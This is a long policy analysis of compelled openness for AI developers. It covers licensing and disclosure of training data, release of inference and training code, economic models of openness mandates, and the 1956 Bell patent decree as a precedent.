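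Kristelia García, a law professor writing for ProMarket, argues that licensing deals for text are creating a barrier to entry in AI. OpenAI reportedly agreed to pay News Corp, which owns *The Wall Street Journal*, $250 million over five years. A startup can't afford many deals of that size. García expects human writing from before about 2022 to become more valuable as AI-generated text fills the web, because models trained mostly on other models' output can deteriorate. Exclusive contracts raise the barrier most, but some of García's examples may not be exclusive. Reddit, for instance, has licensed its content to both Google and OpenAI.

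Fully open models provide a more direct test, because their developers used only data that they could publish or describe in full. Researchers built the Common Pile, the collection of public-domain and openly licensed text, partly for this purpose. They trained two seven-billion-weight models on it, one on one trillion tokens and the other on two trillion. These performed about as well as Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, which Meta trained on unlicensed text with similar amounts of computing power. They performed much worse than Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, but Alibaba trained that model on 36 trillion tokens.

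The Apertus team used web text but removed pages from sites whose owners had opted out of AI crawling, including pages from before they opted out. The team's 70-billion-weight model averaged 67.5% on its general language tests, against 67.3% for Llama 3.1 70B and 69.8% for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B. Researchers connected with the project also trained otherwise similar models with and without the restricted sites. Leaving the sites out made almost no difference to general knowledge but lowered performance in specialised fields such as biomedicine, where a few publishers own much of the best text.

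Ai2 published the pre-training data for OLMo 3, a collection of about nine trillion tokens, along with its post-training data. OLMo 3, released in November 2025, came close to Qwen3 32B on reasoning tests after training on about a sixth as many tokens. Some of the post-training data was reasoning written by other developers' open-weight models, so Ai2 didn't have to pay experts to produce all of it but did depend on companies that had already built strong reasoning models.

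These results suggest that obtaining general web text is not much of a barrier for newcomers, at least for models of this size. All three projects remain far behind the frontier, but they also used far less computing power, so the gap doesn't show how much they would gain from better data. The results also don't show whether a newcomer could match the feedback and user records behind the best commercial models. Those records and feedback are probably large developers' strongest data advantages, and the public summaries cover them least.

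An order to share feedback or user records would create its own problems. A developer that had to give rivals the examples it paid professionals to write would have less reason to commission them. For licensed text, García suggests opening the original source. Under this proposal, a publisher that signed an exclusive deal with an AI company could keep it exclusive for about six months. After that, any developer could use the same material at a price set by law, which would be unattractive enough to encourage publishers to negotiate non-exclusive deals instead. A dominant developer wouldn't have to hand over somebody else's property, but startups would benefit only if they could afford the legal rate.

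### Legal obstacles to publishing whole datasets

Copyright is the most obvious obstacle to disclosure, because permission to train on a book often doesn't include permission to republish it. Some datasets also contain pirated works. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims over about 500,000 pirated books, although the judge had found the training itself lawful. Law360's *Grok Draws 3 Copyright Suits Over AI Training With Books* reports similar piracy claims against the companies behind xAI's Grok. A legislature could protect developers from liability for complying with a mandate, but authors would then bear any losses from the republication of their work.

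A mandate could also override the terms on which developers license training data. But a news publisher whose archive became public that way could no longer charge other buyers much for it, and publishers might refuse to license their work in future.

Personal data is even harder to disclose because the people it describes have no contract with anyone. European law gives them some rights to have their data deleted, but a developer can delete it only from its own files, not from copies that thousands of strangers have downloaded. User conversations would be the worst case, since people tell chatbots about their health, employers and families.

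Datasets can also contain illegal material that nobody has noticed. In 2022 the German nonprofit LAION released LAION-5B, a dataset of links to 5.85 billion captioned images on the web. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported more than 3,200 entries that pointed to suspected images of child sexual abuse, about 1,000 of which outside organisations had confirmed. LAION withdrew the dataset and published a cleaned version in August 2024 with 2,236 links removed, but it couldn't recall copies of the original. Human Rights Watch examined a tiny fraction of the dataset and found 170 photographs of Brazilian children, some with the children's names.

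LAION had published only links, so a full list of sources can be nearly as dangerous as the data. A German court later ruled that an exception for scientific research allowed LAION to copy a photographer's picture while building the dataset. A dominant commercial developer probably couldn't rely on that exception, and the ruling didn't cover publishing full copies.

Another reading of the LAION case is that Thiel could find the images only because the dataset was public. A closed developer might have the same material in its files without knowing it. AI Accountability Lab points out that the section on illegal content in xAI's summary for Grok describes no measures to remove child abuse images, so outsiders can't tell from that section what the company did.

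### How far dangerous abilities spread with the data

A large text dataset gives people few new abilities by itself. Training takes about six calculations per weight per token, so a model with 70 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens needs about 6.3 × 10²⁴ calculations. A chip that sustained 400 trillion calculations a second would take 4.4 million hours, which would cost about $17.5 million at $4 an hour. Anyone with that much money and the skill to train a model could download Common Crawl today, or start from an open-weight model that is already better than the one they would make.

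Disclosing small, carefully chosen datasets can be risky because people can use them to fine-tune an existing model. For example, if a developer pays virologists to test its model and correct its mistakes, a few thousand of their corrections could teach an open-weight model something that no website explains clearly. Records of refusal training can also be risky to disclose if they pair dangerous questions with notes on what a correct answer would contain.

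The material that a developer removes may be more dangerous than what it keeps. A filter like the one in the *Deep Ignorance* experiments separates documents related to biological threats from a much larger number of harmless ones, which gathers the dangerous documents in one place. An order to publish "training data" wouldn't cover these rejected documents, because the model wasn't trained on them, but an order to publish everything the developer collected would. Drafters should explicitly exclude rejected material from disclosure.

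The issue is most acute for biological models, which learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary text. Their developers have sometimes left out data on viruses as a precaution. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, trained its Evo 2 model on about nine trillion DNA letters but excluded viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants. The model performed poorly on tasks involving those viruses.

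The precaution is only partly effective, because Evo 2's weights are public and so are many viral sequences. In 2025, James Black and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller version of Evo 2 on sequences from 110 viruses that infect humans. The model became better at predicting the sequences of viruses that weren't in the fine-tuning data. It also gained a slight ability to identify mutations that help the COVID-19 virus evade immunity, scoring 0.6 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This result is weak, but it shows that someone with the missing data can undo some of the protection.

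Controls may work best on data that nobody has published yet. In February 2026, researchers including Jassi Pannu and Doni Bloomfield proposed five "Biosecurity Data Levels" in the journal *Science*, modelled on the safety levels for laboratories. Most biological data would remain open, but restrictions would be stricter for new data connecting a virus's genes to traits such as how easily it spreads. Scientists would need approval to use the most sensitive data inside secure computing systems.

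The proposal targets the right data, since such laboratory measurements are scarce, expensive and more informative to a model than another bare sequence. But it would slow some legitimate work on vaccines, and it depends on other countries adopting similar rules. A disclosure mandate should at least not conflict with the proposal. Otherwise, one law could require a company to publish restricted measurements it had used to train a model, while another law prohibited their publication.

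### Letting outsiders check the data

Disclosure may do more for outside scrutiny than for competition. With the dataset, researchers can check whether a model was trained on the answers to a test used to evaluate it, investigate where a bias came from, and find illegal material. Authors can find out whether a developer used their work. These uses need far less computing power than training a model, so universities and charities could benefit, not only rich competitors.

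Most checks on training data don't require publishing it. A developer could run a search service that lets people look up whether a page or passage is in the dataset, with limits that stop anyone from reconstructing the whole. An inspector could verify that the service covered all the data. Approved researchers could also run their own analyses on the developer's machines. Ai2 already offers a tool that traces passages in its OLMo models' answers to matching text in the training data.

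The European Commission has recommended that developers tell copyright owners, on request, whether they scraped a particular website, but compliance is voluntary. In December 2025 OpenAI urged Californian lawmakers not to require developers to tell copyright holders whether a model's training data includes their works (Wu, 2025, *OpenAI Urges Lawmakers to Drop Copyright Focus*). Requiring developers to answer such questions would give authors more useful information than the European or Californian summaries do, without making developers distribute the works.

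## Release of code and training methods

Even with enough chips and data, a company can't train a good model without the right software and a lot of experience. People often call both "the code", so an order to release "the code" could cover several things, some far more valuable to a rival than others.

### Four things called "the code"

Inference code runs a finished model, training code produces its weights, and data-processing code turns raw material into a training dataset.

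The developer's know-how is harder to define. Some of it is in files, such as the settings for the final run, the logs of failed runs, and the reinforcement learning environments in which a model practises. An environment is a task with an automatic way of scoring the result, such as a faulty program with tests that pass only once the model has repaired it. Barber and Denain cite a news report from September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Other know-how exists only in people's heads, such as a sense of which warning signs matter early in a training run.

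An order could name all four, but an inspector could check some of them much better than others.

| | What an order could name | How an inspector could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Inference code | The software behind the commercial service, for a named model and type of chip | Run it with the weights and compare its answers and speed with the service |
| Data-processing code | The filters, including any small models they use | Run it on a sample of raw data and compare the result with the developer's dataset |
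| Training code | The software and settings for a named run | Repeat the start of the run and compare the model's errors with the developer's logs |
| Know-how | Experiment logs, environments and a number of hours with the engineers | Examine the developer's records and interview staff |

Repeating even 1% of a $100 million training run would cost $1 million, so an inspector might test training code only on a small model. Such a test would miss faults that appear only when thousands of chips run together. Know-how is the hardest to check. A developer could hand over thousands of logs without explaining which ones mattered, and nobody could prove that an engineer had left something out. Microsoft's rivals waited more than three years for usable descriptions of its software interfaces, which were much simpler than AI training methods.

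### DeepSeek's inference code

DeepSeek kept the training code for R1 private but has been much more open with its inference code. On 20 October 2026 it released DeepInfer, the software behind its own commercial service, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek open-sources inference framework with support for Nvidia and Huawei chips* (2026). On 1 December it added the code it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's Ascend chips. Over two hours of real traffic, the model typically began answering in 277 milliseconds and generated about 138 tokens a second for each request, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026).

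A company that already has the weights can use this code to serve the model faster and more cheaply, and may also gain a choice of chips. *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* (Chu, 2026) explains that developers have tuned most inference software for Nvidia's chips, and that companies using Huawei's had to spend a lot of time adapting it. An order to release inference code for several makes of chip could therefore increase competition among chipmakers as well as among hosts.

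Other companies may still struggle to match DeepSeek's figures. Requests in the sample averaged about 98,400 input tokens, but for 97.2% of those tokens DeepSeek could reuse calculations from earlier requests, which it keeps in a cache shared between machines. That left about 2,800 tokens per request to process. A host without the cache would have to process about 36 times as many. The components that DeepSeek hasn't fully released include this cache and the software that balances requests between copies of the model, according to Zhong Xinlong, a researcher quoted in Science and Technology Daily's *DeepSeek再开源 国产算力再提速* (2026).

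DeepSeek had no duty to release any of this. But a developer under a mandate could also hold back the parts that save the most money and still comply with an order for "production inference code". A drafter could prevent this by requiring the code to reach a stated speed and cost on named chips.

Inference code is much less useful without the weights. Hosting companies would have no model to run, though other developers might use some of the techniques in their own models.

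### How much better methods are worth

A better training method can save a company money by reaching the same performance with fewer calculations. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that such improvements had cut the computing needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. If a developer's secret methods saved computing on anything like that scale, disclosing them would transform the market.

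Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out where this gain came from. They took a small modern model, removed recent improvements and measured how much more computing it needed. Together, the improvements they tested accounted for less than a 10-fold gain. Even with other researchers' estimates for improvements they hadn't tested, the total was less than 100-fold.

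They then trained models of several sizes and found an explanation for much of the difference. Today's language models use a design called the transformer, which replaced an older one, the LSTM, after 2017. The transformer needed about 8 times less computing than the LSTM to reach a modest level of performance, but 29 times less to reach a higher one. Extending this trend to the training runs of 2023 gave a factor of 352. A better rule for dividing computing between a larger model and more data contributed a factor of 3.7, and the remaining improvements a factor of 2.6, for a combined factor of roughly 3,400.

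Most of the gain came from two changes that help more as training runs get larger. A developer with a small budget would have seen perhaps a 20-fold gain over the decade, less than it got from better chips.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates the effect with invented figures for a method that makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁰ calculations and 4 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁵. On chips that sustain 400 trillion calculations a second and rent for $4 an hour, the small run would cost about $280 without the method, which saves $25. The large run would cost about $28 million, and the method saves $21 million. If a court published such a method, nearly all the benefit would go to companies that could already afford the large run.

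Few rivals are in that position. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times more on computing in 2025 than MiniMax and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu) combined. A shortage of chips also makes it harder for a company to test whether a disclosed method works on its own model.

The evidence for this scale effect is still thin. Gundlach and colleagues trained models with fewer than 30 million weights and extrapolated to runs more than 10,000 times larger. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which estimated efficiency gains from larger models, didn't have enough data to test the effect. But the result fits the history of the transformer, and methods designed for enormous training runs probably help small ones less.

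Data-processing code may be worth more to a smaller rival than training recipes. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined public training recipes from different years between 2019 and 2025 with public datasets from the same period. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. A company that received a leading developer's filters could apply them to free web archives and get some of this benefit without seeing the developer's dataset.

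Even Patel and Han's largest runs were small and would cost less than $30 at the rental price above. They expect careful filtering to matter less for big models, which can learn from a lot of mediocre text. They also think their comparison undervalues training methods. Much of the research on those methods has gone into keeping huge runs from failing, and that benefit can't be measured in a small run.

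### How quickly a disclosure loses its value

Methods are still improving quickly. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Epoch AI guesses that better methods and data together cut the computing needed for a given capability about tenfold a year, with a plausible range from twofold to fiftyfold. The range is wide because developers rarely disclose how much computing they used, and because nobody has good figures for post-training.

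The price of using a model at a given level of performance has fallen even faster than that central guess. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest price of reaching particular scores on five benchmarks. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could do as well for $0.0004 a question. On average, the price of a given score fell 13-fold a year. It fell 75-fold a year when a model had first reached the score, slowing to 4.7-fold a year two years later.

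These figures are prices, so they also reflect competition and cheaper chips. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new capability. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a separate study of open-weight models, which attributed a fall of about threefold a year to better algorithms and one of 1.3-fold to hardware.

Even so, the figures suggest that disclosing a method would give a rival only a brief commercial advantage. Suppose the method let the rival offer a given level of performance at a tenth of the market price. If prices kept falling 13-fold a year, everyone else would reach that price in about 11 months. At the faster rate that follows a new capability, it would take about six months.

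Progress may also have sped up recently. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined OpenAI's published figures on its models' error in predicting a fixed sample of the company's code. Since early 2026 this error has fallen about seven times faster than it did from 2022 to 2025. Larger training runs may explain some of the change. If much of it comes from better methods, a description of OpenAI's 2024 methods would be worth little today, but a description of this year's could be very valuable. A mandate would therefore need to require regular updates, and the first disclosure could lose most of its value during lengthy litigation.

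A company loses its commercial advantage once everyone has the same training method, but a model that can help someone build a weapon is no less dangerous when it becomes cheap to make. If training methods become ten times more efficient each year, a training run that costs $28 million today will cost $280,000 in two years. If their efficiency only doubles each year, it will cost $7 million.

Some gains in training efficiency will come without a mandate, so disclosing a secret method mainly makes them available sooner. A method that cuts training costs threefold is equivalent to about six months of progress if the field's efficiency improves tenfold a year, and 19 months if it improves twofold. Both figures assume that the method works at the user's scale. It might save much less time for someone with few chips.

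### Is code the safest thing to open?

Releasing code looks safer than releasing weights because code contains none of the model's abilities. Anyone who downloads the weights needs only a suitable machine to use any dangerous abilities the model has, while someone with a frontier developer's complete training code would still need data, engineers and hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of computing. These requirements rule out nearly all criminals and terrorists, leaving large AI companies and governments, which have more to lose and are easier to identify and deter.

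These organisations may also learn the methods without disclosure. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up?* describes a repeated cycle in which one leading developer makes an advance, others work out how it was done, and the gap closes. OpenAI kept the methods behind o1, its first reasoning model, secret, yet DeepSeek appeared to catch up within months. On this view, disclosure would save rivals some time and money but add little risk.

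The opposing argument is that methods can contribute to models that don't exist yet. Published weights are a copy of one model, which falls behind as newer ones appear. A developer can combine a published method with its own discoveries and train a stronger model than the one the court wanted to open. It can also leave out the original developer's safeguards. Organisations with the most computing power gain the most, which may include a hostile state, and nobody can withdraw the method from them.

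Better methods could also make dangerous training harder to detect. *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that governments could monitor large clusters of chips and restrict the biggest training runs. As methods improve, a developer can build the same dangerous model with fewer chips, so governments would have to monitor ever smaller clusters. Eventually, developers could train such a model in places that nobody monitors. A mandate that published frontier methods would make this happen sooner, even if the first companies to use them were respectable.

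Some files are dangerous even if the person who gets them can't afford a large training run. An environment that teaches a model to break into computers and scores its attempts automatically could help someone make an open-weight model better at hacking for a small fraction of the cost of building one. Someone who wants to collect documents about biological weapons can find them with a filter designed to remove them. An order should exclude both kinds of file, even if it requires the rest of the developer's environments and data-processing code.

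The claim that code is the safest part to release is strongest for inference code. Such code lowers the cost of running dangerous open-weight models, but people can already run those. It could also affect training indirectly. Zhong expects that moving inference to Chinese chips would free some of the most advanced chips for developing new models.

Whether a mandate should cover training methods depends on whether the regulator is more worried about individuals or rival states. Publishing the methods would give individuals far fewer dangerous tools than publishing weights would, but it could help a rival state more. It is also one of the few options that would directly help a competitor train a frontier model, but rival states could read anything published for competitors.

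A regulator could instead share recent methods in confidence with a few vetted rivals. This would be harder to police than sharing search data, which recipients can delete when their licence ends. Engineers who learn a method will remember it and may take it to their next employer. Limiting the order to methods at least a year old would reduce the risk, but frontier rivals would probably have worked out many of them already.

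## How developers respond when openness is compelled

A mandate can specify what a developer must share, but the developer usually still sets its prices, chooses which models to release and decides how much to spend on the next one. If it expects to lose customers because of the mandate, it may change any of these decisions, and the result may not be what the regulator intended.

### A theory of fees and openness

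In the November 2026 version of their paper on the economics of foundation models, Xu and colleagues analyse three companies over two periods. In the first period, a developer sells access to the only available model. An application maker pays per unit of use and spends money adapting the model into a product. In the second period, a rival offers a competing model, and the application maker chooses between the two models.

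The first developer begins by choosing a high or low fee and a level of openness. Openness here covers anything that makes the model easier to adapt, including weights, documentation, tools and permissive licence terms. If the developer is more open, the application maker can afford to build a better product, and people use it more. But some of what the developer discloses also makes the rival's model cheaper to adapt later.

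Experience has the opposite effect. By working with the first model, the application maker's staff learn how it fails and how to test and correct it. This makes it cheaper to adapt the same family of models in the second period, but doesn't help with the rival's model. A number, k, measures how strong this learning is.

In the second period, both developers charge the low fee and are fully open, because they face no later competition. The application maker therefore weighs what its experience would save it if it stayed with the first model against what the first developer's earlier disclosures would save it if it switched to the rival's. It stays if k × Q is at least as large as the first developer's original openness, where Q is both the quality of the first-period product and a measure of how much people use it.

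The developer has three strategies worth considering. With "Harvest", it accepts losing the customer, so it is fully open and charges the high fee while it can. With "Defend", it charges the high fee but limits its openness enough to keep the customer. With "Dominate", it charges the low fee, which encourages so much use that the customer learns enough to stay even if the developer is fairly open. In Xu and colleagues' main example, the developer prefers Harvest when learning is weak, Defend when it is stronger, and Dominate when it is strongest.

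### How a mandate can raise the fee

In that example, the application maker earns 5 per unit of use, the high fee is 2.5, the low fee is 0.5, and openness ranges from 0 to 1.5. The application maker's most profitable first-period quality is (1 + openness) × (5 − fee) ÷ 2.

Suppose k is 0.26. Without a mandate, the developer chooses Dominate, with the low fee and openness of 1.41. Quality is 5.42, and 0.26 × 5.42 is 1.41, just enough to keep the customer. The developer earns 9.5 over the two periods, compared with 8.8 from Defend and 7.8 from Harvest.

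If a regulator requires full openness (1.5), quality at the low fee of 0.5 would rise to 5.63, but 0.26 × 5.63 is only 1.46, so the customer would leave in the second period. The developer then has no reason to keep its fee low, because it would earn 2.8 in the first period at that fee and 7.8 at the high fee of 2.5. It therefore charges the high fee. The application maker responds by spending less on its product, and first-period quality falls to 3.13 even though the model is more open.

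In the second period, the application maker switches to the rival's model and quality rises from 13.55 to 14.06. But welfare, the companies' profits plus the users' benefit, falls by 13.0 in the first period and rises by only 8.4 in the second. Over both periods, the rival gains 7.0, while the application maker loses 7.1, users lose 2.8 and the first developer loses 1.7. Xu and colleagues call this an openness trap.

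The outcome depends heavily on k, as these results from their equations show.

| Strength of learning (k) | Strategy without a mandate | Openness | First-period fee | Welfare without a mandate | Welfare with full openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | Harvest | 1.50 | 2.5 | 154.2 | 154.2 |
| 0.21 | Defend | 0.36 | 2.5 | 57.9 | 154.2 |
| 0.25 | Dominate | 1.29 | 0.5 | 145.4 | 154.2 |
| 0.26 | Dominate | 1.41 | 0.5 | 158.7 | 154.2 |

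The mandate does the most good when the developer would otherwise choose Defend, because the developer would already be charging the high fee and could not raise it further. The mandate does harm only when k is above about 0.257, and the theory covers values only up to 0.267. The units are arbitrary, and the size of the gains depends on assuming that users' benefit grows with the square of quality. The example therefore shows that a mandate can do harm, but gives no reason to expect that it usually will.

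### When the trap disappears

The trap depends on experience with one model being almost useless with another. Xu and colleagues also modeled experience that carries over, giving it a separate coefficient. The trap disappeared once that coefficient passed about 0.005, far below the 0.26 above. An application maker that already supports many models, as the coding startup Windsurf did, probably has a lot of experience that carries over. A regulator could measure how much carries over by giving similar teams different amounts of practice with one model, then comparing what each team spends to adapt that model and a rival's to the same standard.

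Small changes in costs can also reverse the mandate's effect on welfare. In a variant where the high fee is slightly lower and k is 0.26, the mandate reduces welfare. It raises welfare if each unit of use also costs the application maker 0.25 in computing or other resources.

A mandate can also bring in a rival that would otherwise stay out of the market. Suppose entry costs the rival 5 and k is 0.2. Without a mandate, the first developer can limit its openness to 0.78, which makes entry unprofitable, and charge the high fee in both periods. Mandating full openness lets the rival in and raises welfare from 37.9 to 149.2, net of the entry cost.

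The theory doesn't fit published weights well because it leaves out self-hosting and competing hosts. If the developer raised its fee after publishing its weights, the application maker could get the same model from another host. The trap is more relevant to an order that requires better documentation, tools or hosted fine-tuning but leaves the developer as the only host.

Under an order of that kind, the regulator could also control the fee. If it required full openness and held the fee at 0.5, welfare in the example would reach 168.8, higher than without any mandate, but the developer's profit would fall from 9.5 to 2.8. In the theory, the lower profit does no damage because the model already exists and no future model needs funding.

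### When a developer would rather pay the penalty

Xu and colleagues assume that the developer obeys, but in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025) let it refuse. Their regulator sets an openness threshold between 0 and 1 and a penalty for releasing a model that falls below it. They had in mind laws that exempt open models from some duties, so the penalty can be the cost of meeting those duties instead of a fine.

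The developer of a general model first agrees on a revenue split with a specialist that wants to adapt the model. The developer then chooses how open to be, and the specialist decides how much to fine-tune. Greater openness reduces the developer's revenue and makes the release more expensive to prepare, but it also lowers the developer's hosting costs and improves its reputation. For the specialist, openness makes fine-tuning cheaper but adds hosting costs. If the model is almost completely closed, fine-tuning is so expensive that the specialist does hardly any.

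The developer compares the penalty with the cost of reaching the threshold. In Qiu and colleagues' formula, it keeps the model closed if

penalty < threshold × [(revenue share − reputation benefit − hosting cost) × final performance + starting performance].

A higher threshold therefore needs a higher penalty, and so does a stronger model, because its developer has more revenue to lose.

For example, in their equations, if a strong model has a starting performance of 1 and the developer and specialist split the revenue equally, the developer earns 0.49 by keeping the model closed. With a threshold of 0.2, a penalty of a little over 0.25 is enough to make the developer comply. With a threshold of 0.5, it would lose 0.15 by complying, so no penalty works. It instead pays any penalty up to 0.49 and withdraws the model if the penalty is higher. In the full theory, the two companies can renegotiate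 the split, and a larger share may persuade the developer to comply.

Regulation can benefit both companies when the initial model is weak. With a starting performance of 0.1 and no regulation, the developer earns 0.047 and the specialist 0.049. If they agree that the developer gets 70% of the revenue and makes the model half open, fine-tuning raises performance to 0.26, and they earn 0.053 and 0.117. But once the split is agreed, the developer could earn 0.069 by keeping the model closed. An openness threshold of 0.5 with a penalty of 0.02 makes this less profitable than keeping the agreement.

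A competition authority is more likely to be dealing with a strong model. Qiu and colleagues find that regulation can then at best transfer money from the developer to specialists, who do more fine-tuning as a result. That may still be worth doing, but the authority should expect resistance. Microsoft incurred more than €1 billion in further penalties before it complied with the European Commission's 2004 order. A court can keep raising its fines, which the theory doesn't account for, but a developer could also stop offering the model in that country. The theory also includes only one developer, so it can't show whether customers would be able to switch to another.

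### The Bell patents

Both theories depend on assumed numbers, but the Bell System provides a real example of a government making a dominant company share its technology. In 1949 the United States sued to break up Bell, which ran most of the country's telephone network. Bell's manufacturing arm made more than 90% of American telephone equipment, and its operating companies bought everything from that arm. The Defense Department, which relied on Bell's research, lobbied against a break-up. A 1956 consent decree ended the case, leaving Bell whole but making it license its 7,820 existing patents free of charge. Bell could charge reasonable royalties on later patents, and it had to stay out of every industry except telecommunications.

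*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) measured the effect by counting how often other companies' new patents cited Bell's. It compared 4,533 Bell patents with about 70,000 others from the same years and technical fields that had attracted the same number of early citations. The two groups were cited at similar rates until 1954. From 1955, when the likely terms of the decree were already known, to 1960, other companies cited the Bell patents 17% more than they otherwise would have. Most of the rise came from young, small companies and individual inventors, whose citations increased by 32%, compared with 6% for everyone else.

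Four large companies, including General Electric, already had access to Bell's patents through earlier agreements. They didn't cite the patents any more than before, which suggests that the decree caused the rise, rather than growing interest in Bell's fields. The American Economic Association's *Antitrust and innovation* (2021) puts the value of the additional patents at up to $5.8 billion. This is an upper limit because it assumes that nobody would have made those inventions without free access to Bell's patents.

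Watzinger and colleagues found that the decree led to almost no additional innovation in telephone equipment, the industry it was meant to open, even though about 42% of the patents were mainly useful there. Bell's operating companies still bought from Bell's own factories and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else, so a competitor could use the patents but had hardly anyone to sell to. Innovation did increase in fields where Bell didn't compete, such as measuring instruments, audio equipment and motor vehicles. The journal version of the study (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) reached the same conclusion.

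Bell treated the transistor differently, licensing its patents on standard terms from 1952, while the lawsuit was still going on, partly to avoid provoking the government. More than 100 people from 40 companies attended a nine-day course that included a factory visit, and 30 companies then bought licences for an advance of $25,000 each. Citations to these patents rose by about 52% from 1953, though Watzinger and colleagues warn that the true effect may be smaller because the transistor was an exceptional invention. The decree cut the royalty from 2% to zero in 1956, with little further effect. Being able to get a licence, and probably the course as well, seems to have mattered more than the price.

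### From telephone patents to AI models

The failure in telephone equipment is the most useful lesson for AI because a dominant developer could also control the phones, office software or cloud service through which people use AI. In that case, an order to share its model could help companies in medicine or manufacturing while leaving the market for general assistants as closed as before. To open that market, a regulator would also need to give rivals a way to reach customers, as the European Commission tries to do in its Android decision.

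The size of the effect is much harder to apply to AI models. A patented invention is already described publicly, so a licence only removes the legal obstacle to using it. Bell's licensees still had to design products, build factories and find customers. A company that receives a model's weights gets a nearly finished product and can start selling it within days. Rivals would therefore benefit sooner than Bell's licensees did, but the developer would also lose more, because rivals could sell an identical service instead of inventing something new.

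An order to disclose training methods looks more like the Bell decree, since the recipients would still have to build their own models. But developers keep many of these methods secret, so disclosure would give rivals new information as well as permission to use it. The transistor course is a good precedent for requiring the developer's engineers to explain their methods in person.

Another difference is how long the technology stays valuable. American patents then lasted 17 years, and the older Bell patents in the study still had about four years left in 1956. Bell's technology was still valuable after the seven-year lawsuit. New AI models appear every few months, so an effective order would have to cover models that don't exist yet, whereas the free licences in the Bell decree covered only existing patents.

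Neither formal theory subtracts the harm that people might do with a more open model, so a welfare gain in either one isn't a sufficient reason to require developers to publish weights. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that a regulator would have to consider safety separately. In Xu and colleagues' example, with k at 0.25, full openness raises welfare by 8.8. If the expected harm from misuse exceeded 8.8, the mandate would do more harm than good, even though it avoids the openness trap.

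### Would developers still invest?

The strongest economic objection to compelled sharing is that it deters companies from building frontier models. If competition among hosts drives the price down to the cost of running a model, the price won't cover the cost of training it.

Suppose a model costs $1 billion to develop and earns $150 million a month, after running costs, for ten months until a better one replaces it. The developer makes $500 million in profit. If it has to publish the weights after three months, and competition then cuts its monthly earnings by 80%, it loses $340 million. It breaks even if the delay is just under six months, and makes $260 million if the delay is eight months. These figures are invented, but any developer considering a new model would make a similar calculation.

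Rivals may also invest less, because a company that expects to receive the leader's weights next year has less reason to spend heavily on its own model. A mandate could therefore lead many companies to sell the same model and fewer to try to build a better one of their own.

Supporters of mandates can point out that Bell kept investing. The staff of its research laboratories doubled from 6,000 in 1950 to 12,000 in 1960, and its patenting stayed only slightly below the level expected from its share of each field. But Bell was a regulated monopoly with a permitted rate of return, so it had little reason to cut research. It could still charge for new patents, and it didn't sell products in the industries where other companies used its old ones. An AI developer would have none of these protections if it had to publish every new model for free.

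A better reply is that competition can also encourage investment. Watzinger and colleagues cite a theory by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Ufuk Akcigit in which compulsory licensing has two opposing effects. It helps companies that have fallen behind catch up, and close competitors spend more on research because each has a chance of taking the lead. But it also makes leading less attractive by shortening the time a leader can profit from its position. The second effect was largely absent outside telecommunications in the Bell case, so the 17% rise is little help in judging which effect would be larger for AI.

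Developers such as Moonshot AI and DeepSeek keep training new models after publishing their weights, but they publish by choice. If they used distillation to learn from closed models, as American developers allege, some of their progress depends on investment in closed models that a mandate might discourage.

A developer might also redirect its spending instead of cutting it. After the decree confined Bell to telecommunications, the company concentrated its research there. An AI developer that had to publish its general models could spend more on applications, private data or specialised systems that the order didn't cover. It could also stop selling its best model and use it only inside its own products. A drafter could extend the order to any model behind a commercial product, but the developer would then have reason to delay launching new products.

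A delayed release would protect investment, but the developer in the example above needs almost six months to recover its costs, and by then rivals could probably download something better. A licence fee would allow an earlier release, but the regulator would have to set it without knowing how many companies would buy a licence or how soon a better model would appear. The regulator would also need to announce the terms before developers commit money to training, because a company that can't predict what a court will later make it share has to plan for the worst case.
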